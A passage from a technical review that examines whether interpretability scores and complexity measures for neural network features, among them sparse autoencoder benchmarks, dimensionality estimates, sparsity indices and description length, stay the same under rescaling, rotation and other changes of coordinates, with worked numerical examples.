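They call a matrix coherent if it meets this requirement for every feature, meets the corresponding one for every input, and satisfies a covering condition. This condition requires each input to lie close to the weighted averages of the features active on it, and each feature to lie close to the weighted averages of the inputs on which it is active. They prove that, under one further assumption, the inputs and features of a coherent matrix have similar large-scale shapes. For example, if the inputs lie on a circle, the features have to divide it into arcs.

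### One feature and three photographs

Suppose a layer has two features, and we want to score the first. Its activations are 6 for a cat, 4 for a dog and 1 for a car. The second feature's activations are 0, 0 and 5. A separate encoder gives the cat and the dog a cosine of 0.8, and gives each of them a cosine of 0.2 with the car. The weighted average is

(24·0.8 + 6·0.2 + 4·0.2)/34 = 0.62.

The table shows how changing only the first feature's activations affects each score. The interpretability index here uses the top two images instead of five, and the Tversky thresholds come from the same three photographs.

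| Change to the feature | Interpretability index | Weighted average | Tversky score | Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Multiply by 10 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Add 10 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Square | 0.80 | 0.75 | no pair left | 0.10 |

The interpretability index depends only on the order of the activations, so no strictly increasing function can change it.

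Multiplying the activations by a positive constant c doesn't change the weighted average, because c² appears in both sums and cancels. Adding a large number to the activations makes the weights nearly equal, so the score moves towards 0.4, the plain average of the three similarities. Squaring the activations concentrates the weight on the cat and the dog. Rescaling the activations to run from 0 to 1 before computing the weights would remove the effect of adding a number, but squaring would still affect the score in a larger set of images.

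Multiplying or shifting a feature's activations changes their average in the same way, so the Tversky score keeps the same active images. Squaring the activations changes which images are active. The average of the squares is 17.7 and the dog's squared activation is only 16, so the cat is the only active image and there is no other to compare it with.

Scatter changes even when one feature is multiplied by a constant, because that feature is also one of the coordinates that determine the distances. Multiplying both features by the same number would leave scatter unchanged. Adding 10 leaves all the distances unchanged but gives the car much more weight.

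A ReLU network computes the same function if one neuron's activation is multiplied by a positive constant and its outgoing weights are divided by that constant. An SAE with ReLU allows the same rescaling, because halving an atom's length compensates for doubling its activation. A score for a single feature therefore should not depend on the feature's scale, but scatter does. There is less reason to require that the score stay the same when activations are squared, because no later linear map could undo the squaring.

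Multiplying a feature's activations by a negative constant reverses their order. This matters for the hidden neurons of a SwiGLU MLP, which can change sign without affecting the network's function. In the example, changing the sign makes the car and the dog the top two images, and the index falls from 0.8 to 0.2. For such neurons, a researcher has to score both ends of the activation range or give a reason for choosing one.

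### Rotating the layer

If the layer and the feature rotate together, the feature's values are still 6, 4 and 1, so the index and the weighted average stay the same. So does the Tversky score, provided every other feature in the dictionary rotates too. The same is true of any invertible linear map. Scatter also uses distances between activations, so if the feature's values are held fixed, it stays the same only under similarity transformations.

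The scores can change if the researcher keeps scoring the same axes after the activations are rotated. A 45-degree rotation gives activations of (4.24, 4.24) for the cat, (2.83, 2.83) for the dog and (−2.83, 4.24) for the car. The second axis now responds most strongly to the cat and the car, so its index is 0.2 and its weighted average is 0.37.

The cat and the dog still rank highest on the first axis, so its index remains 0.8. But its Tversky score falls from 1 to 0.5, because the cat now activates the second axis too and the dog does not. A feature's Tversky score therefore depends on the other features in the dictionary. The negative value for the car also creates negative weights in the weighted average, and scatter isn't defined for negative activations.

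Because scores depend on direction, Klindt and colleagues looked for directions that score higher than neurons. In an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, they clustered the activations and used the cluster centres as directions. These scored higher on average than the layer's 256 neurons and than directions from principal component analysis or an SAE. The average index was −0.0159 for the clusters and −0.0188 for the best SAE, but the units are arbitrary, so these numbers show the ranking but not how large the improvement is.

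### A second geometry in the external encoder

The weighted average can depend on the coordinates of the separate encoder even if it is invariant to every linear change in the network under study. Its similarities are cosines between that encoder's embeddings, so stretching the embedding space unequally or adding the same vector to every embedding can change them. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding (1, 1) to both gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), which have a cosine of 0.8.

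Real encoders differ in how large such a common component is. An encoder is anisotropic if its embeddings concentrate around some directions instead of spreading evenly. Filus and Pokuciński measured this on Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The average cosine between two image embeddings was 0.52 in CLIP and 0.33 in BLIP2, which both relate images to text, and 0.07 in DINOv3, which is trained on images alone.

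They then scored SAEs using each of the three models as the separate encoder. MonoSemanticity scores were consistently highest with CLIP, then BLIP2, then DINOv3, the same order as the models' average cosines. The average cosine affects the score because a feature whose activations are unrelated to the images' content should have a weighted average close to the plain average of all cosines, about 0.52 with CLIP and 0.07 with DINOv3. A score of 0.5 would therefore be unremarkable with CLIP but high with DINOv3. Subtracting the average embedding before computing the cosines would remove the common component, but not the effect of unequal stretching.

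The Tversky score avoids this problem and sometimes matches visual impressions better. One DINOv3 feature responded to animals, textures, boats and food. Its MonoSemanticity score, around 0.3, was slightly higher than that of a feature for islands and musical instruments, but its Tversky score was lower (0.05 against 0.12). Across features, the two scores had rank correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs trained on DINOv3. For CLIP, they ranged from 0.22 to 0.90.

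Agreement between two scores doesn't show which is better, so Filus and Pokuciński also tested whether the scores predict the effect of deleting features. They trained a linear classifier on the SAE codes, removed the features it relied on most for a class, and measured how much its accuracy on that class dropped. The table shows the correlation between this drop and each average score across 18 SAEs per model, with four features removed.

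| Model | Tversky score | MonoSemanticity score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| DINOv3 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| BLIP2 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The Tversky score was clearly better only for CLIP, the most anisotropic model. It would also give misleadingly high scores to unrelated features that always fired together, because all the images that activated them would count as similar. Filus and Pokuciński suggest checking how much the model's embeddings vary among the images that activate a feature, which again relies on distances between embeddings.

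The interpretability index also depends on how similarity is measured, since a red car and a red parrot are similar in colour but not in class. Klindt and colleagues tested LPIPS against human answers from an earlier study, in which people saw the images that activated a neuron most and least, then picked which of two new images also activated it strongly. Judgments based on LPIPS agreed with people moderately well in the early layers of a ResNet50, with an AUROC of up to 0.71, and less well in later layers.

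### Ratings by people and language models

When people rate features, the scores depend on the raters' own sense of similarity rather than on an encoder. The task of picking between two images uses only the order of the activations, so applying an increasing function to them doesn't affect it, but reversing their sign does.

For features of language models, another language model usually does the rating. It reads texts that activate a feature strongly and writes a description. A judge, often the same model, then uses this description to predict the feature's behaviour on new texts. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, compare three forms of this prediction, which have different invariances:

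- The judge predicts whether the feature is active. Multiplying by a positive number or squaring non-negative activations leaves zeros at zero, so the correct answers stay the same. Adding a constant can make every text count as active.
- The judge predicts which of ten equal intervals, up to the feature's maximum, contains the activation. Multiplication cancels out, but shifting or squaring can move texts between intervals. A single extreme value can also push nearly all other texts into the lowest interval.
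- The judge ranks three texts, one each from the low, middle and high part of the feature's own distribution. Only the order counts, so any strictly increasing function leaves the answers unchanged.

Zhang and Wang propose the ranking task. They tested all three on 80 synthetic features, each with a correct description and one that swapped high and middle activations. The ranking task scored the correct description higher for all 80 features, and the intervals did so for 67. Methods that test only whether the feature is active did so for at most 22, because they ignore activation strength and the swap doesn't change which texts are active.

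Results on the ranking task also differed between features in the same dictionary. Across more than 600 SAEs, Zhang and Wang sorted features by their average share of the total activation. The judge ranked all three texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the top quarter and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The gap is small, but the top quarter contains the features that contribute most to the codes. However, the sorting depends on scale, because doubling a feature's activation and halving its atom raises its share without changing the reconstruction. The comparison therefore needs a convention, such as atoms of equal length.

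### What partly random dictionaries score

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether good scores require learned features. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with versions that kept one part close to its random starting values:

- A frozen decoder keeps random atoms, while the encoder learns when to use them.
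- A soft-frozen decoder lets each atom move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.
- A frozen encoder keeps random readout weights, while the decoder and the activation thresholds can learn.

The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, as rated by a language model, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On sparse probing, which tests how well a single feature predicts a labelled concept, they scored 0.69 against 0.72. On causal editing, which tests whether swapping feature values between inputs changes one fact about a subject while leaving others the same, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

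These numbers overstate how well any single baseline performs, because they come from different baselines. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on sparse probing but only 0.55 on causal editing. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on causal editing and 0.66 on sparse probing. In tests across several layers, models and baselines, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and in 20 of 30 on causal editing.

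A soft-frozen atom is also only partly random. It can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and still have a cosine of 0.6 with any perpendicular direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an atom has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given true feature, but 0.6 may be enough to be useful. Even a smaller learned part can support good scores. Raising the minimum cosine with the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95, which caps the cosine with a perpendicular direction at 0.31, lowered the causal editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the sparse probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

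The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for coherence because coherence scores depend on which inputs activate a feature. With either type of frozen decoder, the encoder still learns which inputs activate each feature, so coherent features are not surprising. With random readout weights, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on interpretability, whereas trained SAEs averaged 0.90. The language model's ratings reflected this difference, but the experiment shows more clearly that they provide little evidence about whether the atoms are right.

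### Trained, untrained and random features

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used stricter baselines in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They compared SAEs trained on CLIP embeddings with an SAE with random weights, and with random activations. The images came from CUB, which has bird photographs with labelled attributes, and COCO, which has everyday scenes with labelled objects.

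| Measure | Reaction to untrained or random features |
|---|---|
| MonoSemanticity score, averaged over features | barely changed |
| Feature Monosemanticity Score, which uses a predictor trained on labels | barely changed on CUB, but reacted on COCO |
| Preservation of nearest neighbours | fell for random activations, rose for the untrained SAE |
| MATCHScore | fell clearly |
| TAPAScore | fell almost to zero |

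A coherence score that is the same for trained and untrained encoders is no evidence that training found meaningful features. A good measure should stay the same under a change of coordinates, because that only redescribes the same features. But an untrained encoder responds to different inputs from a trained one, so its features are different.

The two measures that passed rely on labels rather than a separate encoder. MATCHScore treats a feature as active if its activation is above zero. For each labelled attribute, it builds a group of up to three features, each time adding the feature that best covers what the group still misses. The score measures how well the images that activate at least one feature in the group match the images with the attribute. It doesn't change if a feature's activations are multiplied by a positive number, or under a linear change of coordinates if the SAE is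 transformed to match. Like Network Dissection's IoU score, it depends on the list of concepts.

TAPAScore tests whether these matches reflect the attribute itself or something that often appears with it. Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a plain or spotted breast on the same bird. Features matched to "spotted" should switch on when the spots appear, and features matched to "plain" should switch off. The score is the average change in features matched to the added attribute minus the average change in those matched to the removed one. For everyday scenes, the edits only remove objects.

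Passing this check doesn't make the two measures interchangeable. On the bird images, SAEs with higher matching scores also tended to respond better to the edits, but on the everyday scenes the correlation was near zero for groups of features and negative for single features. Averaging over all features also puts the MonoSemanticity score at a disadvantage because, as Klotz and colleagues acknowledge, it is meant to rate single features, not whole SAEs.

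### Sparsity can produce specific features

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) shows how a score can rise with sparsity instead of learning. Benson et al. studied AlphaEarth, a model that represents each 10-metre square of land with 64 numbers. For each feature, they counted how many of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, its activation could detect with an AUROC of at least 0.65, including groups it detected by being inactive. The count depends only on the order of the activations, so applying an increasing function to them or flipping their sign doesn't change it.

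A typical original dimension detected 12 groups, while 88% of features in a trained SAE detected at most one. This is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because 80% of the features detected no group and only 8% detected exactly one. The share detecting at most one was also about the same (89%) with a frozen random decoder.

A short calculation explains this. If a feature is simply on or off, its AUROC for a concept is

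½ + (t − p)/2,

where t is the share of the concept's pixels on which it is active and p is the share of other pixels. To reach 0.65, the feature must be active on at least 30% of the concept's pixels, even if it never fires elsewhere. These SAEs use 16 of 1,024 features per pixel, so an average feature is active on only 1.6% of pixels. Most features cannot reach the threshold for any common concept, whatever their atoms are.

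Benson and colleagues found the same for spatial scale. A feature's activation typically stayed correlated over 23 km with the random decoder and 20 to 33 km with trained ones, compared with 1,240 km for an original dimension. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* also attributes the higher scores of SAE features mainly to sparsity and wider dictionaries.

Reconstruction separated the two kinds of dictionary much better. The trained SAEs left 2.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 22% for the random decoder. Korznikov and colleagues also found significantly better reconstruction with full training in all 30 comparisons. But good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features either. In a synthetic test with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, one type of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only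 three of the features.

### Noise in the benchmarks

A difference of 0.03 between a trained and a partly random SAE matters only if it exceeds the noise in the score. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured the noise in SAEBench, the most widely used collection of SAE tests. Chanin ran each test five times on one SAE, trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B that Korznikov and colleagues used, and calculated from the spread how much two single scores must differ for the difference to be reliable.

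This threshold was 0.035 for sparse probing with one feature, so the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is too small to establish from a single run. The threshold was 0.016 for ratings by a language model, so the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 may be real, though Korznikov and colleagues rated only 200 features per SAE, in one run. These thresholds cover only the randomness in scoring, and retraining the SAE adds further variation.

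Chanin also checked whether scores rise as an SAE trains, and whether they track the SAE's true quality on synthetic data with known features. One of the two tests that did badly was Targeted Probe Perturbation, which removes the features most important for recognising one class and checks whether recognition of other classes suffers less. With 500 features removed, its score fell during training. With the standard ten removed, its score had almost no correlation with how closely the SAE's atoms matched the true directions in the synthetic data.

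Spurious Correlation Removal deletes features to remove a bias from a classifier. At its standard setting, it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 features removed, its scores had a correlation of −0.64 with true quality. Chanin recommends against using either test.

The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing called sae-probes, which uses 113 data sets instead of five. Its threshold for a reliable difference was 0.004 with one feature and 0.008 with five features. Even this test did not reliably separate SAEs of the same type. Chanin trained four variants of one design, each from three random seeds. On several other tests, including the usual form of sparse probing with one feature, a different variant scored best for each seed.

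## What do complexity measures depend on?

Complexity measures may count dimensions, active neurons, layers of computation or bits, and what a measure counts largely determines which changes of coordinates affect it. For example, a count of neurons depends on the axes, but a count of dimensions may depend only on lengths and angles, or on neither.

### Dimensions weighted by variance

No invertible linear map changes the rank of a layer's activations, but rank counts a direction that contains only a trace of noise as a full dimension. Softer counts start from the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the activations' covariance matrix, which are the variances along the principal components. The most common is the participation ratio,

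(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If D directions have equal variance and the others have none, the participation ratio is D. Adding a direction with a tiny variance barely changes the ratio, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*.

The effective rank is a similar count based on entropy. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along component i, the effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). The table gives an example for a layer of two uncorrelated neurons.

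| Change | Variances | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Exact rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 1 | 1.47 | 1.65 | 2 |
| Double both axes | 16, 4 | 1.47 | 1.65 | 2 |
| Double the second axis | 4, 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Multiply the second axis by ten | 4, 100 | 1.08 | 1.18 | 2 |

Effective rank also depends on convention. Some researchers compute it from standard deviations instead of variances, which raises the value in the first row from 1.65 to 1.89.

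A rotation leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, and multiplying all activations by c multiplies the numerator and denominator of the participation ratio by c⁴, so the ratio stays the same. Both soft counts are therefore suitable for a residual stream with RMSNorm, whose built-in symmetries are similarity transformations. Unequal stretching generally changes both counts, and whitening makes every full-rank spectrum flat, so both then equal the number of dimensions whatever the data. In a ReLU layer, rescaling single neurons can change the participation ratio without changing the network's function.

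A single high-variance direction can also dominate the participation ratio. If one direction has variance 10,000 and 999 others each have variance 1, the ratio is only 1.21.

The number of recorded inputs matters as well. Chun and colleagues find that with P inputs and Q neurons, under certain assumptions, the measured ratio satisfies on average

1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true.

With 200 inputs and 100 neurons, a true dimensionality of 50 would be estimated as about 29. A correction for this bias leaves out products in which the same input or the same neuron appears twice. In a test on Llama 3 with about 48 sentences per language, the uncorrected estimate was much too low, although it still showed dimensionality rising towards the middle layers and then falling.

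The correction for neurons leaves out products that change under rotation, so the result depends on the axes. This correction is reasonable for brain recordings, where the recorded neurons are a sample from a larger population. In an artificial network, researchers can record every neuron, so they need only the correction for inputs. That correction uses only dot products between inputs, which rotation preserves.

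Even in suitable coordinates, variance is a poor measure of what a network computes. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a list of binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new inputs, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. In a plot of the two largest principal components, the points clustered by the easy feature alone. A spectral measure would therefore give the hard feature little weight, although the network has to report both.

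Fitting a linear map to data can also change a model's dimensionality, so a measurement taken after the fit depends on the map as well as the model. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted a linear map to each of 20 vision models to predict which of three images people consider the odd one out. They then generated artificial answers from each fitted model and refitted all 20 models to those answers. The model that generated the answers predicted them best in fewer than 80% of simulations, even with millions of answers. Avitan and Golan attribute the errors mainly to how the maps changed the models' geometry, and partly to higher effective dimensionality after fitting.

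### The dimension of a curved surface

The intrinsic dimension of data is the dimension of the smooth surface on which they lie. Points spread evenly around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the angle alone locates each point, but their participation ratio is 2. An invertible linear map can turn the circle into an ellipse, but it cannot change the intrinsic dimension. Neither can a smooth nonlinear change of coordinates, provided that its inverse is also smooth.

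Researchers have to estimate the dimension from a finite sample, however, and the usual estimates rely on distances. The TwoNN method compares each point's distance to its nearest neighbour, r₁, with the distance to its second nearest, r₂. Suppose that the points have constant density near the point in question. The volume of a ball of radius r on a d-dimensional surface grows as r^d. Given r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of that radius, so

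P(r₂/r₁ > x) = x^(−d).

The average of ln(r₂/r₁) is then 1/d, which gives an estimate of d. Similarity transformations leave r₂/r₁ unchanged, but unequal stretching can change it. For example, if a point at the origin has neighbours at (1, 0) and (0, 1.5), the ratio is 1.5, and doubling the second coordinate raises it to 3.

With unlimited data, stretching the surface would not affect the dimension estimate, because at a small enough scale the surface looks flat and evenly covered both before and after. But if we have only 100 points scattered over a unit square and shrink the second coordinate by a factor of 1,000, the points lie in a strip 0.001 wide, with an average spacing of about 0.01 along its length. The estimate will then be close to 1, although the strip is still two-dimensional.

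TwoNN can fail without any change of coordinates. In *IDEST*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) placed up to 200 points at equal intervals along a helix, which is one-dimensional, and TwoNN's estimate grew without limit as they added points. With this spacing, a point's two nearest neighbours are equally far away, so ln(r₂/r₁) is close to zero. A common maximum-likelihood estimator also gave the wrong dimension. Chun and colleagues found that TwoNN greatly overestimated the dimension of noisy data, because noise spreads points in every direction at small scales.

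Mordacq and colleagues instead use the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight lines between points that connects them all. For n points on a d-dimensional surface, its length grows roughly as n^((d−1)/d). They compute the length for samples of different sizes, find the slope m of log length against log n, and estimate d as 1/(1 − m). For points on a line segment, the length hardly grows with n, so m is about 0 and d is about 1.

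This estimate is less sensitive to stretching when the sample is large. If a linear map stretches every distance by a factor between a and b, the length of the shortest tree also changes by a factor between a and b. This shifts the logarithm of the length by a bounded amount, which doesn't affect the slope as n goes to infinity. The slope can still change in a finite sample, and the vision models in the study have about as many dimensions as the sample has points.

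Across 33 vision models trained without labels, those with a lower estimated dimension tended to have higher linear classifier accuracy, with a rank correlation of around −0.8. An invertible linear map of the activations can change the estimated dimension, but it doesn't change the accuracy of the best unregularised linear classifier. The correlation is therefore evidence about the coordinates that training produces, and stretching the activations could weaken it without making any model less useful.

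### Sparsity

A sparse representation uses few neurons at a time, so every measure of sparsity needs axes. Three common ones react differently to scale. The first counts the nonzero activations. The L1 norm, ‖x‖₁, adds up their absolute values. The Hoyer index divides the L1 norm by the Euclidean length ‖x‖₂ and rescales the result,

(√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1),

so that a vector with one nonzero coordinate scores 1 and a vector with n equal coordinates scores 0. The table shows all three for the activations (3, 1, 0).

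| Change | Active neurons | L1 norm | Hoyer index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 0.64 |
| Double all coordinates | 2 | 8 | 0.64 |
| Triple the second coordinate | 2 | 6 | 0.43 |
| Rotate the last two coordinates by 45° | 3 | 4.41 | 0.46 |

Only the count of nonzero activations is invariant to all the built-in symmetries of a ReLU layer. The count is harder to use with GELU or SwiGLU, because their activations are seldom exactly zero. The researcher then has to choose a threshold and adjust it to each neuron's scale.

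Fel and colleagues applied the Hoyer index to the atoms of their ResNet50 dictionary. Some atoms lay almost entirely along one neuron and others were spread over many, but this spread had no clear relation to how hard the features were to decode. Rescaling individual neurons would change the index, even if each atom still used the same neurons.

Lampinen and colleagues did find that harder features had sparser representations in their small networks. They rescaled each neuron to variance 1 and fitted a logistic regression to predict the feature from the neurons. They then used a softmax to turn the absolute values of the coefficients into shares, so that each share is proportional to the exponential of the coefficient's absolute value. The sparsity score is one minus the ratio of the shares' entropy to the largest possible entropy.

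This score depends on rotation but not on the scale of single neurons, which the first step removes. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons with variance 1, and the regression has coefficients 2 and 0. The score is 0.47. After a 45-degree rotation, both coefficients are 1.41 and the score is 0, although the regression's predictions are the same. The finding therefore applies to the layer's neurons, not to its activation space as a whole. Neurons are a reasonable choice because the networks use a variant of ReLU that also permits only permutations and positive rescalings.

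The softmax also makes the score depend on the size of the coefficients, not just their proportions. Coefficients of 1 and 0.5 give a score of 0.04, while 4 and 2 give 0.47. Hard features account for less variance, so a regression may need larger coefficients to decode them, which would raise their score even if the same number of neurons took part. This may explain some of the effect but probably not all of it, because when Lampinen and colleagues followed the neurons of one network through training, only some of those that had first responded to the easy feature later responded to the hard one.

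### How early a linear readout can find a feature

The complexity score of Fel and colleagues depends on which layers a feature is readable from. For a feature with values z and a network with n layers, their formula amounts to

K = 1 − (1/n) Σ Var(z)·R²,

where the sum runs over the layers, and R² is the share of the feature's variance that the best linear readout from that layer predicts. If z has variance 1 and R² is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in three layers, K is 0.5.

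Invertible linear maps do not change any of these terms. Composing a readout with the inverse map preserves its predictions, so the best readout has the same error before and after. This holds even if the map differs from layer to layer. K therefore depends much less on coordinates than the participation ratio or any measure of sparsity does.

A ridge penalty, which adds λ‖w‖² to the prediction error, removes this invariance. Suppose one neuron's activation equals the feature's value, which has variance 1, and λ is 0.1. The penalised readout shrinks the weight slightly and reaches an R² of 0.99. If we divide the activation by ten, an equally good prediction needs a weight ten times as large, which makes the penalty a hundred times as large, and R² falls to 0.17. Yao and colleagues note that a probe with such a penalty is equivariant only under changes that preserve lengths. Fel and colleagues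 say in their main text that their readouts have a Gaussian prior, which usually amounts to a ridge penalty, but the formula they derive has no penalty.

K also depends on the scale of the feature. For example, if z has variance 4 and the average R² is 0.5, K is −1. Fel and colleagues report that the variance is typically around 1 in their data, but a dictionary does not fix this scale, so a comparison between dictionaries should standardise every feature first.

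The invariance also requires the feature's values to be already fixed. Fel and colleagues obtained their features by non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates activations by sums of atoms without negative entries. This suits a ReLU layer, whose activations are never negative, but a rotation can make them negative, and the factorisation would then have to use different atoms.

K depends on the number of layers, even if the network's function stays the same. Suppose a feature becomes perfectly readable halfway through a network with 10 layers, so that K is 0.5. Now add five residual blocks at the end whose weights are all zero. They pass the activations on unchanged, so the network computes the same function, but the feature is now readable in 10 of 15 layers and K falls to 0.33. K can rank features within one network, but a difference in K between two networks may reflect only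 how they divide their computation into layers.

By using linear readouts, Fel and colleagues also assume that each layer makes features as easy as possible to read linearly. If a layer stores a feature in a nonlinear form that a later layer can use, K overestimates the feature's complexity.

Some of their related results depend on the neuron axes, even though K does not. To measure redundancy, they set 10%, 50% or 90% of the neurons to zero and measured how much the CKA similarity between a feature and the last layer fell. They report that complex features are less redundant by this measure. In a rotated layer, setting the same coordinates to zero would remove different directions.

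### How many neurons it takes to read a label

Some information is available only from several neurons together. Suppose two neurons each take the value −1 or 1, and the label is whether they differ. Neither neuron alone gives any information about the label, but together they determine it.

Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, use partial information decomposition to measure this. The method splits the information that a layer has about a label into parts. Some parts are available from one neuron only, some are available from any of several neurons, and some require a combination. Each part has a degree m, the smallest number of neurons from which one can obtain it. If part k has size Πₖ, the complexity is the weighted average

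C = Σ Πₖmₖ / Σ Πₖ.

It ranges from 1, when single neurons provide everything, to the number of neurons in the layer.

| Encoding | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Four classes, with one binary neuron for each | 1 |
| 16 classes, as binary numbers in four neurons | 1.67 |
| One bit, whether two eight-level neurons lie on opposite sides of a threshold | 1.89 |
| One bit, the same kind of comparison with three neurons | 2.83 |

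The single bit in the third row scores higher than the four bits in the second, so C does not measure the amount of information. The third row scores slightly below 2 because of how the researchers define shared information. The decomposition does not specify a definition, and other definitions would give other values.

Renumbering the neurons doesn't change C, and neither does any one-to-one relabelling of a neuron's values, such as rescaling it, flipping its sign or applying a one-to-one nonlinear function. Mixing neurons can change C. With the definition that Ehrlich and colleagues use, the two neurons with values −1 and 1 have a complexity of 1.42. If we rotate them by 45 degrees, the first new neuron is zero whenever the old neurons were equal, and the second is zero whenever they differed. Either new neuron alone determines the label, so C falls to 1.

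A high value of C therefore means that the label is hard to read from individual neurons, though it may still be easy to read from the layer as a whole. This is reasonable to measure for the networks in the study because the layers analysed use tanh, a function that levels off like the sigmoid, and rotations are not among their built-in symmetries.

The measure also works only when activations take a limited number of values. For continuous activations, the mutual information is typically either infinite or constant. Ehrlich and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks whose neurons could output only four or eight values. In an ordinary network, a researcher would have to sort activations into bins after training, and the result would depend on the bins.

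The number of possible parts grows from 7,579 for five neurons to over 7.8 million for six, so the researchers computed C exactly only for layers with five neurons. In a network that reads handwritten digits, C fell during training and was lower in later layers. For larger layers, they combined neurons into groups and treated each group as one unit. If each group has g neurons, the true complexity lies between the value for the groups and g times that value. This range is still informative for pairs of neurons, but dividing a layer of 4,096 neurons into five groups would put about 820 in each, making the upper limit about 820 times the lower one.

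### Description length

Description length treats an object as simple if it has a short description. Kolmogorov complexity makes this exact as the length of the shortest program that produces the object. This length depends on the programming language, but a program in one language can run in another if we add an interpreter of fixed length. The choice of language can therefore change the complexity by at most a constant, as Fel and colleagues explain. The constant matters little for very long sequences, but for a single feature it may be larger than the difference we want to measure.

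In practice, researchers use a specific code instead of the shortest possible program. For activations and a dictionary, the code must describe which atoms are active, how strongly each is active, what the atoms are, and what error remains. The total length of the description depends on several choices.

**Precision.** Describing a real number exactly can take infinitely many bits, so the researcher must choose a rounding step. If the activations become ten times as large and the step stays the same, each coordinate needs about 3.3 more bits. Using the same step for all coordinates also treats errors in all directions as equally important, which amounts to choosing an inner product. A researcher could instead set the precision by how much an error changes the network's output, a criterion that would not depend on the coordinates.

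**Code.** Rotation changes the code length only if the code treats the axes separately. For example, rotating two uncorrelated Gaussian coordinates with variances 4 and 1 by 45 degrees gives both variance 2.5 and makes them correlated. Encoding each coordinate separately then takes 0.32 more bits per input. A code that describes both coordinates together can use the correlation to avoid the extra bits.

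**Dictionary and number of inputs.** Suppose activations have 64 dimensions, and we store each weight and each entry of an atom with 8 bits. With 1,024 atoms, 16 of them active, each input needs about 116 bits to identify the active atoms and 128 bits for their weights. With 16,384 atoms, 12 of them active, it needs about 139 bits to identify them and 96 for their weights. If both dictionaries leave the same error, the larger one saves about 8 bits per input. But storing its additional atoms takes nearly 7.9 million bits, so its total description is shorter only when there are more than about 930,000 inputs.

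An invertible linear map A can move every dictionary atom d to Ad and leave the codes unchanged. The number of bits needed to record which atoms are active and their weights then stays the same, but the number needed to describe the atoms themselves and the remaining error may change. Description lengths are comparable between two representations only if both are computed with the same precision, coding scheme and data set.

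### A measure derived from axioms

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations*, try to justify a complexity measure by proving that it is the only one with certain properties. The measure concerns a classifier that divides activation space into two classes. If many examples lie close to the boundary, a researcher may need many labels to place the boundary correctly. Let p be the density of the activations. The measure is

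ψ = 2∫p / (probability of the smaller class),

where the integral runs over the boundary. For a small distance t, the numerator multiplied by t is approximately the probability that an example lies within t of the boundary.

Their uniqueness theorem uses four axioms:

- **Locality.** The numerator adds up contributions from points on the boundary. Each contribution may depend on the point's position, the density there and the direction in which the boundary faces.
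- **Linearity.** Doubling the density doubles the contribution.
- **Isotropy.** Moving or rotating the boundary doesn't change the contribution if the density stays the same.
- **Normalisation.** A boundary through the centre of a standard Gaussian distribution has a complexity of 2√(2/π), or about 1.60.

The proof starts from isotropy, which rules out any dependence on position or direction and leaves only the density. Linearity then requires the contribution to be cp for some constant c. For the Gaussian in the last axiom, the integral is 0.40c and each class has probability one half, which gives 0.80c. This equals 1.60 only if c is 2.

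The isotropy axiom, which says that all directions count equally, ties the measure to the ordinary inner product. Without it, the contribution could be 2p√(nᵀBn), where n is the unit normal to the boundary and B is any positive-definite matrix whose first diagonal entry is 1. All these measures satisfy the other three axioms if the Gaussian boundary in the last axiom is perpendicular to the first axis. Each one measures distance from the boundary with a different inner product. Isotropy makes B the identity in whatever coordinates the activations have, so the theorem cannot justify those coordinates.

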